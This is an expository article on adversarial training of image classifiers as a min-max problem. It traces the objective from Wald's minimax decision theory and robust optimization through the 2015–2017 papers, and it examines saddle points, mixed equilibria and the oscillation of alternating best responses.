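# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and what Danskin's theorem does and does not justify

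## What is adversarial training, and what does it minimize?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. For each training input, the trainer searches within a fixed limit for the change that maximizes the classifier's loss, then trains on the changed input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated the method as an optimization problem, a minimum over a maximum, in a form that robust optimization had long used. They also gave a mathematical reason to think that the training procedure makes progress on this problem.

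### Ordinary training

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its output also depends on a vector of adjustable parameters θ, of which a neural network can have millions. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

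Ordinary training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small, and it does so with gradients. The gradient of the loss in θ, written ∇θL, is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone moves. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a short step the opposite way:

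θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇θL(θ, x, y) over the batch)

Here η is a small positive step size. The trainer repeats this many thousands of times.

Two further definitions explain why such a step helps. The directional derivative of a function f at θ in the direction h is the rate at which f changes when one starts to move from θ along h:

f′(θ; h) = limit of [f(θ + th) − f(θ)] / t as t shrinks to 0 from above

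A direction h is a descent direction of f at θ if every sufficiently small step along it lowers f, meaning that there is some T > 0 such that f(θ + th) < f(θ) whenever 0 < t ≤ T. If the directional derivative along h is negative, h is a descent direction, and if it is positive, h is not. If it is zero, h may or may not be a descent direction. Where f is differentiable, the directional derivative equals the inner product of h with the gradient. For h = −∇f(θ), it is therefore −‖∇f(θ)‖², which is negative unless the gradient is zero.

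That argument requires the gradient of the function we want to lower, and this gradient may not exist at a kink. For example, |θ| has no gradient at 0. It does have directional derivatives there, but it rises at rate 1 in both directions, so it has no descent direction.

A network can have a low average loss on ordinary images and still misclassify images very close to them. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% when an attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An altered input that is nearly indistinguishable from the original but misclassified is called an adversarial example.

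### The worst-case objective

Robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set S, which contains the changes δ that the adversary may add to an input. The standard choice is the l-infinity ball of radius ε, which holds every δ whose largest entry is at most ε in absolute value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the notes to the code released by Mądry and his co-authors, sets ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and lets each value change independently. The altered images then form a box in 3,072 dimensions, centred on the original image. The altered image must also be valid, with no value below 0 or above 255. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) includes this requirement in the constraint, while other presentations often leave it implicit.

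The box stands in for the set of images that look the same to a person, because nobody has a good mathematical description of that set. Training a classifier against one choice of S does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it, such as a slight rotation of the picture.

With S fixed, adversarial training replaces the average loss by the average of the worst losses:

minimize over θ the function ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

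E is the average over the distribution of examples (x, y). In practice, the trainer averages over a finite training set. Most of the mathematics concerns one example at a time. With x and y fixed, let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y), and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in S. Then φ is the robust loss on that example, and its average over examples, ρ, is the robust risk. A perturbation that attains the maximum is called a maximizer, and there may be several for the same θ.

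The objective combines two tasks people were already working on, attacking a given network and training a robust one. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds θ fixed and looks for the δ in S that makes the loss on one example largest. The outer minimization then looks for the θ that makes the average of these worst-case losses smallest. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Madry point out in a tutorial chapter, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, that the adversary moves second because the maximum is inside the minimum. The adversary knows θ in full and may choose a new perturbation for every image and every θ.

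With cross-entropy, a robust loss φ(θ) below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the classifier gives the true label a probability above one half at every point of the set, so no allowed perturbation can produce a wrong answer. On a ten-class problem, a loss above ln 10, about 2.3, means that the true label has a probability below one tenth. Some other label must then have a higher probability, so the attack has succeeded. Liang and colleagues use this value as their mark of success. Between the two values, the loss alone does not determine whether an attack can succeed. Because cross-entropy is never negative, a small average loss limits how many examples can be vulnerable. For example, if the robust risk is 0.07, at most about a tenth of examples have a robust loss of 0.69 or more. These conclusions hold for the true maximum loss, but a low loss reached by a particular attack does not guarantee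 robustness.

For example, a classifier with one parameter, θ, might give the label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where the input x is a single number. If θ = 2 and the input x = 1 has true label +1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−2)), about 0.13. If an adversary can add any δ between −0.25 and 0.25 to the input, the maximizer is δ = −0.25, because θ is positive and the loss therefore rises as the input shrinks. The robust loss is then ln(1 + e^(−1.5)), about 0.20. Adversarial training adjusts θ to reduce this robust loss instead of the loss at the original input, which ordinary training reduces.

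### One training step

For a neural network no such formula exists. The loss is not a concave function of δ, so it can have many separate peaks inside the box, and the box has 2^3072 corners, which rules out trying them all. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that climbs the loss by repeated small steps. (The name comes from treating the climb as descent on the negative loss.) One step reads:

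δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇xL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The gradient is now taken with respect to the input, with θ fixed. The sign function turns each of its entries into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The step uses only the signs because, among all steps whose entries are at most α in size, the sign step has the largest inner product with the gradient, and to first order that inner product is the change in the loss. Π is projection, which replaces a point outside S with the nearest point inside. When S is a box, projection clips each entry, so an entry above ε becomes ε and an entry below −ε becomes −ε. A second clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 255.

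Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at the original x. A public copy of their attack script, *pgd_attack.py*, recomputes the gradient at the current altered image on every step, as above, and that is what people mean by PGD. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 with seven steps of size α = 2. One parameter update then goes as follows.

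1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, say 128 of them.
2. For each image, start from a random δ in the box and run the seven PGD steps, leaving θ alone. Suppose one entry of δ stands at 7 and the gradient there is positive. The step takes it to 9, and the projection brings it back to 8.
3. Freeze the result, δ̄. From here on, x + δ̄ counts as fixed data, exactly as if it had come from the training set. In Kolter and Madry's code this is a single instruction, "detach", which removes the history of how the search arrived at δ̄, so that no derivative can flow back through it.
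4. Compute ∇θL(θ, x + δ̄, y) for each image and average over the batch.
5. Move θ a short way against that average, and start again with a new batch.

Seven steps of size 2 add up to 14, enough to move a pixel value from the original to either limit and almost from one limit to the other. The search starts at a random point because, as Kolter and Madry warn, always starting at the unaltered image may lead training to flatten the loss at exactly that point while leaving steep slopes nearby. The gradient there would then give the attack no useful direction, even though the network had not become robust. According to Madry and colleagues, restarting the search several times per batch brings no benefit, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

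Each training step takes eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training needs only one. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, fewer than the ordinary network. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary network. Their settings have remained conventional. Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, uses the same ε and step size as its defaults for PGD, but with ten steps instead of seven.

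Seven steps of PGD will rarely find the exact maximum. They generally return an approximate maximizer, whose loss is below φ(θ) by an unknown amount. Step 3 would pose a difficulty even if the search were perfect.

### The dependence that training ignores

Suppose that the attack does return an exact maximizer, and write it δ*(θ) to show that it depends on the parameters. The robust loss is then φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*(θ)), and θ enters this expression twice. It enters directly, because the parameters determine the loss on any given image, and again through the perturbation, because a different network has different weak points. If δ*(θ) happened to vary smoothly with θ, the chain rule would give the gradient of φ as a sum of two terms:

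∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*) + Jᵀ∇δg(θ, δ*)

J is the matrix of derivatives of δ*(θ) with respect to θ, so each entry is the rate at which one entry of the worst perturbation changes with one parameter. Step 4 computes only the first term, because freezing δ̄ in step 3 drops the second.

The omission is harmless in the one-parameter example because the maximizer is −0.25 for every positive θ. Small changes in θ don't move it, so J is zero. The slope with δ frozen is −0.75/(1 + e^1.5), about −0.14, and differentiating the robust loss ln(1 + e^(−0.75θ)) directly gives the same number. For a network with millions of parameters, we have no such formula to check against. Its worst perturbation may slide along a face of the box as θ changes, or it may jump from one peak of the loss to a distant one. If it jumps, δ*(θ) has no derivative there and the sum above is undefined.

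The attack computes δ̄ for the old θ and might compute a different one for the new θ, so it is not obvious why the training step may treat δ̄ as a constant. Mądry and colleagues wrote that it is not clear beforehand that the gradient at the perturbed input yields a valid descent direction for the min-max problem. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), which extends the method to networks of cooperating learners, identifies the maximizer's dependence on the parameters as the obstacle to computing the gradient. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, asks students how to differentiate through a maximization. All three use Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the derivatives of functions defined as maxima, and Cevher adds that it applies "under some conditions".

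## Where did the min-max formulation come from?

Mądry and colleagues wrote that min-max formulations have a long history in robust optimization, and traced them back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald also minimized a maximum, but he took it over possible states of the world, not over perturbations of single images.

### Minimizing the maximum risk

The two major problems of statistical theory in the 1930s were testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities. According to MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald*, Wald pointed out in 1939 that both are special cases of one decision problem, for which he defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. He put the minimax criterion in the title of a 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and set out the general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

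In that theory, the statistician observes random data without knowing their distribution F. All that is known is that F belongs to a given class Ω, whose members are the possible states of nature. A decision rule d turns the observed data into a decision, and its risk under F is its average loss when the data follow F. (Wald also counts the cost of collecting the data.) A minimax rule solves this problem:

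minimize over d the maximum over F in Ω of E_F[ loss(F, d) ]

One of Wald's examples is a factory lot with an unknown proportion p of defective units. Inspecting every unit costs too much, so the inspector must accept or reject the lot based on a sample. Each possible value of p is a state of nature, and a minimax inspector picks the decision rule whose maximum risk over all values of p is smallest.

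We can work out a smaller case by hand, in which we toss a coin once and estimate its probability p of heads, with squared error as the loss. If we answer 1 after heads and 0 after tails, the risk is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. If we answer 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails, the risk is 1/16 for every p. The second rule is worse than the first when p is close to 0 or 1, but its maximum risk is a quarter as large. Constant risk is typical of minimax rules, and Wald proved a theorem to that effect in 1939.

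Wald also interpreted the decision problem as a zero-sum game in which the statistician chooses d, nature chooses F, and the statistician loses the resulting risk. (MacTutor notes that historians disagree about how much the 1939 paper owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games.) Nature is an imaginary opponent, used to select a rule that does not depend on guessing F correctly, whereas a classifier may face a real attacker.

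### Optimization with uncertain data

Wald's criterion spread to many other disciplines, as Sniedovich recounts in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. The version closest to adversarial training comes from operations research, where a planner must often fix a decision before learning the exact data of the problem. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two difficulties with the older approach, which minimizes the expected cost under a known probability distribution. The planner rarely knows the distribution precisely, and the expected cost is an integral over many dimensions that is hard to compute even in simple cases. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed replacing the distribution by a set Z of possible data values:

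minimize over x the maximum over z in Z of ℓ(x, z)

This is robust optimization, and Z is the uncertainty set. Researchers neglected the idea until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui, Arkadi Nemirovski and others revived and extended it. Meanwhile, control engineers had independently developed similar methods to keep a system stable when its parameters vary.

Uncertainty may affect the constraints as well as the cost, and a robust plan must satisfy each constraint for every value in the set. For example, a factory has 100 machine hours available and makes x₁ units of one product and x₂ of another, which take 2 and 3 hours per unit. Making 20 of each uses exactly 100 hours. If each hourly figure may be wrong by up to 0.1, the same plan may need 2.1 × 20 + 3.1 × 20 = 104 hours, so it is not robust. In general, the worst case adds 0.1 × (|x₁| + |x₂|) to the hours required.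 The sum of absolute values is the l1 norm of the plan, and an l1 norm also appears below in the robust loss of a linear classifier.

### Where the maximum stands

Soyster's problem contains no probabilities, and Wald's contains them only inside the maximum. If L is the loss on one example, Wald's problem and adversarial training order their operations as follows.

- Wald: minimize over θ the maximum over F in Ω of E_F[L]
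- Adversarial training: minimize over θ the average E[ max over δ in S of L ]

In Wald's problem, nature picks one state that governs all the data, whereas in adversarial training the adversary picks a perturbation for each example separately. The adversary is never worse off for this freedom, because it could still choose the same perturbation for every example.

The one-parameter classifier from the previous section shows the difference. Take θ = 2 and two training examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The loss on each is about 0.13. Suppose the adversary must shift both inputs by the same δ, between −0.25 and 0.25. A shift of −0.25 raises the loss on the first example to 0.20 but lowers the loss on the second to 0.08, for an average of 0.14, and no common shift raises the average further. If the adversary can choose a separate shift for each input, it moves the first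 down by 0.25 and the second up by 0.25, which raises both losses, and therefore their average, to 0.20.

We can still write adversarial training in Wald's form if we choose the class of distributions well. The right class uses the infinity-Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution P as a pile of sand. A distribution Q is within distance ε of P if somebody could rearrange the pile into Q without moving any grain further than ε. The following equality then holds:

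E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = sup over Q within distance ε of P of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

(The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when there is one.) *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for a loss that is continuous or takes only finitely many values. Moving every example to its worst allowed position gives a distribution within ε of P whose average loss equals the left side, so the right side is at least as large. Conversely, for any Q within ε of P, we can pair each point of Q with a point of P at most ε away, so the loss at the point of Q is at most the maximum around its partner. Averaging over the pairs shows that the right side is no larger than the left. In the two-example case, the worst Q puts half its mass at 0.75 and half at −0.75, which gives the average of 0.20 again.

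The distance must not allow a change of label. Otherwise, the adversary could make a correctly classified picture of a dog count as an error by relabeling it a cat. *Adversarial flows* (2024) therefore uses a transport distance that is infinite if any mass moves from one label to another.

The result places adversarial training within distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in a given family. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering this approach in a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The choice of distance matters because other Wasserstein distances limit a kind of average movement instead of the largest one. If the mean distance is limited to 0.25, an adversary could leave nine tenths of the examples alone and move the rest by 2.5. *Adversarial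 Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the worst risk under such a limit is at least the adversarial risk, so robustness in this sense is a stricter requirement than the one adversarial training imposes.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses the equality to study an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the test data. If the attacker moves the training distribution by at most ε, the clean distribution is within ε of the altered one, because the distance is symmetric. The robust risk on the altered data is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the clean data, and adversarial training lowers that bound when it lowers the robust risk.

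### Linear classifiers

Machine-learning researchers were applying robust optimization to linear classifiers years before the discovery of adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013. For such classifiers the inner maximization has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. The margin y w·x is positive when the answer is correct, and the usual losses decrease as it grows. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that makes the margin smallest. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, the sum of the terms y wⱼ δⱼ. The adversary can minimize each term separately by setting δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), which contributes −ε|wⱼ|. This gives

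min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constraint that pixel values remain valid would complicate the formula slightly.

In high dimensions the loss of margin can be large. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and ε is 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The weights' l1 norm is 30.72, so the adversary can reduce the margin by about 0.96. If a coin toss decided the sign of each pixel change, the margin would typically move by only about 0.017. The changes are equally large in both cases, but the adversary chooses the signs so that every change reduces the margin.

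With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the robust loss on one example is

φ(w) = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives the corresponding formula for any norm and shows that the robust problem remains convex in w. It therefore has no local minima above the global one, whereas neural network training problems generally do. The robust problem can also have a solution when ordinary logistic regression has none. If a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, scaling w up always lowers the ordinary loss, so the weights grow without limit. But when the gap between the classes is narrower than twice the adversary's radius, no linear classifier separates the perturbed data. Very large weights then make the loss on some example very large, so the minimizer stays bounded.

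The formula resembles regularization, which commonly adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. But the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight w, the input x = 1 with label +1, and a radius of 0.5. For positive w, the adversary adds ln(1 + e^(−0.5w)) − ln(1 + e^(−w)) to the loss. This added loss is zero at w = 0, about 0.19 at w = 2, and below 0.01 at w = 10. It shrinks once the classifier is right by a wide margin, whereas a regularization penalty would keep growing with w.

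A different uncertainty set does turn the robust loss into ordinary regularization. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Their adversary has one budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of all the disturbances together may not exceed c. If no linear classifier fits the data perfectly, the worst-case total loss is exactly

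c‖w‖ + (the total hinge loss on the undisturbed data)

which is the objective of a standard regularized support vector machine. (The norm of w depends on how we measure the disturbances, and is again the l1 norm if we measure them by their largest entry.) The proof is short. Every choice of w misclassifies at least one example. On that example the hinge loss is on its sloping part, so the adversary can spend the whole budget there and raise the loss by c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several examples gains nothing more.

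Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on robust classifiers, in which every example had its own uncertainty set, as in adversarial training. They called that approach overly conservative because it lets the worst case occur on many examples at once. If m examples share a budget of c, the smallest separate sets that cover every allowed disturbance must give each example the full c, for a total of mc. Their objection is convincing for measurement noise, which is unlikely to hit the weak point of every example simultaneously. It is less convincing for an attacker at test time, who need not share a budget among inputs.

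### Neural networks before 2017

The inner maximum has no closed form for a neural network, so work in 2015 replaced it with a linear approximation. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method and trained networks on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the perturbed input. They also discussed the min-max problem, mainly for logistic regression. Huang and colleagues then made the min-max problem the training objective for a whole network, aiming to replace methods motivated only by heuristics.

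They approximated the network's outputs near x by linear functions and derived two attacks. The first moves the input in the direction that most reduces the probability of the true label. Under an l-infinity limit, this is the fast gradient sign method. The second estimates how far x is from being classified as each wrong label and moves x toward the nearest one. The second attack takes more computation because it needs a separate gradient for each class, so they used only the first during training and kept the second for testing.

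The table gives the accuracy of their networks under the attack that takes more computation. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 1.5 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST, two hidden layers | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 50.1% | 41.0% | 73.8% |
| Goodfellow's mixed loss | 83.6% | 90.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
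| Huang and colleagues | 86.2% | 96.3% | 75.0% | 75.9% |

The min-max objective does best each time, though usually by only a few points over Goodfellow's method, which already trained on one-step adversarial examples. The first column slightly overstates the benefit of both methods, because their networks had 500 units per layer and the ordinary network had 100. In the last column, batch normalization, a routine rescaling of a network's internal values, unexpectedly brought an ordinarily trained network within about two points of the robust one. The attack may have been too weak to reveal a larger difference, since it relied on a single linear approximation at the original image.

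In the same month, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the same objective from robust optimization and gave each training example its own uncertainty set. They considered the exact inner maximization intractable in general, so their algorithm takes one ascent step on the input and one descent step on the parameters, which requires about twice the computation of ordinary training. The ascent step depends on the norm. It follows the sign of the gradient under an l-infinity limit and the gradient itself under a Euclidean limit. Under an l1 limit, it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, and Shaham and colleagues found MNIST digits that their ordinary network misclassified after a one-pixel change. They also mentioned projected gradient descent as an alternative for the inner step but did not test it.

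To measure robustness, Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 adversarial examples that fooled their ordinary MNIST network. Networks trained with the l1, l2 and l-infinity versions classified 34%, 77% and 80% of them correctly. On 1,712 such examples for CIFAR-10, the figures were 56%, 60% and 65%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly in every case, for example from 90.8% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10. However, these adversarial examples all targeted the ordinary network, and a network that resists them may still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at itself. Shaham and colleagues also generated new attacks against the robust networks, which again did better than the ordinary one, but they used only the fast gradient sign method.

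### What Mądry and colleagues added

By 2017, published work already included the min-max objective for neural networks and the procedure of attacking each example and training on the result. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both 2015 papers and listed three differences between those papers and their own work.

The earlier authors had described the inner maximization as hard. Mądry and colleagues examined it by running PGD from many random starting points around each image, up to 100,000 for some. The runs ended at different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. They inferred that PGD solves the inner problem well enough for training. They conceded that much higher, isolated maxima might exist, and conjectured only that other gradient-based attacks would not find significantly better ones.

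They also trained against a multi-step attack, PGD, instead of a single-step one. At large ε, networks trained on fast gradient sign examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD. Training against stronger attacks also required larger networks. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

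The remaining difference concerns evaluation. Mądry and colleagues objected that Shaham and colleagues had tested fresh attacks only with the fast gradient sign method. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixel values between 0 and 1, but no classifier can be that robust, because an adversary who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. The reported accuracy therefore reflects the weakness of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the same effect at ordinary perturbation sizes. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

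They also interpreted earlier attacks as approximate solutions of the inner maximization, and earlier defences as approximate solutions of the whole min-max problem. Training on fast gradient sign examples amounts to solving the min-max problem with the loss replaced by its linear approximation in δ. Training against several attacks at once searches the perturbation set more thoroughly. On this view, one first defines the perturbation set, then judges a defence by the largest loss anywhere in it rather than by its performance against known attacks.

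Mądry and colleagues called the objective a saddle point problem, although a minimum over a maximum need not have a saddle point. For the outer minimization, they appealed to Danskin's theorem, whereas Huang and colleagues had earlier offered their own proposition that the gradient at the maximizer equals the gradient of the robust loss for almost every θ.

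## Is it really a saddle point, or a zero-sum game?

A saddle point of g is a pair (θ*, δ*) from which neither the trainer nor the adversary gains by changing only their own choice. In symbols, every allowed θ and δ must satisfy

g(θ*, δ) ≤ g(θ*, δ*) ≤ g(θ, δ*)

The function θ² − δ² has a saddle point at (0, 0), since it rises as θ moves away from 0 and falls as δ moves away from 0. Game theorists call such a point a pure Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. "Pure" means that neither player randomizes. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues defines a zero-sum game, because one player minimizes the same loss that the other maximizes, but it may have no saddle point.

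### The order of moves

In adversarial training, the adversary moves second. An adversary who had to move first could never do better:

max over δ of min over θ of g(θ, δ) ≤ min over θ of max over δ of g(θ, δ)

For any θ′ and δ′, the smallest value of g(θ, δ′) over θ is at most g(θ′, δ′), which is at most the largest value of g(θ′, δ) over δ. Since this holds for every θ′ and δ′, the max-min value of g is at most its min-max value. The minimax equality holds when these two values are equal. A saddle point exists exactly when they are equal and the outer minimization over θ and the outer maximization over δ both have solutions.

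John von Neumann proved the equality in 1928 for games in which each player randomizes over finitely many options, and Maurice Sion gave a much more general version in 1958. For a continuous g, it is enough that

- g is convex in θ for every fixed δ,
- g is concave in δ for every fixed θ,
- θ and δ range over convex sets, at least one of which is compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions).

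If both sets are compact, a saddle point exists.

The min-max and max-min values can differ even for a simple function. Let g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. For a given θ, the adversary picks the end of the interval farther from θ, so the robust loss is (1 + |θ|)². Its minimum is 1, at θ = 0. If the adversary chooses first, the trainer sets θ = δ and the loss is 0. The min-max value is therefore 1 and the max-min value is 0, so no saddle point exists. The function is convex in θ, as Sion's theorem requires, but it is also convex in δ, where the theorem requires concavity. A neural network's loss generally meets neither condition.

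A robustness guarantee doesn't depend on the equality. If a trained classifier has robust risk v, no choice of allowed perturbations can raise its average loss above v, because v is the average of the largest losses. This holds even if another θ has lower robust risk. In the example, θ = 0 keeps the loss at or below 1 against every δ, although there is no saddle point.

A saddle point would still be useful, because it would provide a fixed set of altered examples on which the robust classifier is also optimal for ordinary training. It would also allow a proof of optimality, since the lowest loss attainable on any fixed set of altered examples is a lower bound on every classifier's robust risk. In the example, the best such bound is 0, so we cannot use it to prove that a robust loss of 1 is the best possible.

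### Randomized players

The equality holds again in this example if the adversary can choose between δ = −1 and δ = 1 by tossing a fair coin. The average loss is then (θ − 1)²/2 + (θ + 1)²/2 = θ² + 1, and the trainer's best choice is θ = 0, which gives a loss of 1. At θ = 0 both values of δ give the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to change the odds. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players choose probability distributions over their options. The average loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so it is both convex and concave in them. Only the adversary has to randomize here, because g is convex in θ. For a neural network, the trainer may have to randomize as well.

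*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which both players randomize. Half of the data have label −1 and lie at x = 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between x = −1 and x = 1. The adversary may move each point by at most 1. One classifier labels points left of −1/2 as +1, the other labels points right of 1/2 as +1, and both label all other points −1. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data, and an adversary who knows which one is in use can make it misclassify every point.

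Now suppose that a fair coin selects the classifier after the adversary has moved the points. Whether a point that starts at 0 moves left or right, only one of the two classifiers gets it wrong, so the error rate falls from 1 to 3/4. If the adversary also tosses a coin for each point at 0, neither player can gain by changing strategy. This equilibrium holds only if the learner is restricted to these two classifiers and their mixtures, since a classifier that always outputs −1 would misclassify only half of the data under any attack. If the adversary sees the result of the learner's coin toss before moving the points, it can again cause an error on every point.

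Meunier and colleagues proved that the minimax equality holds when the trainer chooses a distribution over classifiers and the adversary may move each input at random within distance ε. The loss must be nonnegative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, meets these requirements under mild continuity conditions on the network. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it must be capped to meet them. The adversary always has an optimal strategy, but the trainer may only be able to approach one, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. Randomizing gives the adversary no additional power against a fixed classifier and matters only when the adversary chooses its strategy before the trainer does.

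A single deterministic network can still have a higher robust risk than the best mixture. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that there is no equilibrium in a game where neither player randomizes. The loss counts errors, and the adversary's objective includes a small penalty on either the share of points moved or the average distance, so moving an input is worthwhile only if it changes the classifier's answer. Under the penalty on the share of points moved, the adversary moves every point with label +1 out of the strip just inside the region where the classifier answers +1. The points left in the strip have label −1, so the best classifier for the altered data answers −1 there. The old attack is no longer the best one against this new classifier.

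The penalty is essential to this result. Pinot and colleagues show that, without it, an equilibrium can exist for two classes with bell-shaped distributions on a line. The adversary shifts every point toward the boundary by the full budget, and the same boundary remains the best one, provided the shift doesn't carry the class centres past each other. Standard adversarial training has no such penalty, since PGD perturbs every image, including those the network already misclassifies. The proof that no equilibrium exists therefore doesn't apply to it.

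Pinot and colleagues also trained a randomized mixture that classified 55% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag disputed gains of this kind in 2022, arguing that adaptive PGD overestimates the robustness of randomized ensembles. They designed an attack that succeeds where adaptive PGD fails.

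For two classes, the min-max and max-min values can be equal even without a randomized classifier. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved this in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) for a broad family of continuous losses that fall toward zero as the margin grows, including the logistic and hinge losses. The adversary chooses a distribution for each class within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the original, and the classifier may be any measurable function. The equality may fail if the classifier is restricted to the far smaller set of functions that a network of fixed size can represent.

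### Alternating best responses

Even where a saddle point exists, a natural procedure may never reach it. Suppose the adversary finds the worst perturbations for the current classifier, the trainer fits a new classifier to them completely, and the two repeat these steps. If g = (θ − δ)² and θ starts at 1, the adversary chooses δ = −1, the trainer moves to θ = −1, the adversary switches to δ = 1, and so on forever. The robust loss is 4 after every round, although θ = 0 would give 1.

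That example has no saddle point, but Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues found the same oscillation in a game that has one (*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, 2022). They train a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Each input feature xᵢ has mean yμᵢ, where the label y is +1 or −1, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then shift its mean to zero or past it. The game is not convex-concave, because the hinge loss is convex in the perturbation.

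Suppose a feature has mean μ = 0.01 for class +1, and the adversary can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the adversary shifts the mean to −0.01. A classifier fitted to the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the original mean the other way, to 0.03, and the next fit makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same nonzero sign for two rounds in a row. They also gave a class of distributions on which the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the weight penalty is large enough.

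The equilibrium perturbation shifts each non-robust feature by exactly μᵢ instead of ε, so its mean becomes zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful information, so the best classifier gives it zero weight. Because the weight is zero, the adversary loses nothing by using less than the full budget. Robust features still receive the full shift of ε. Balcan and colleagues proved that every pure equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

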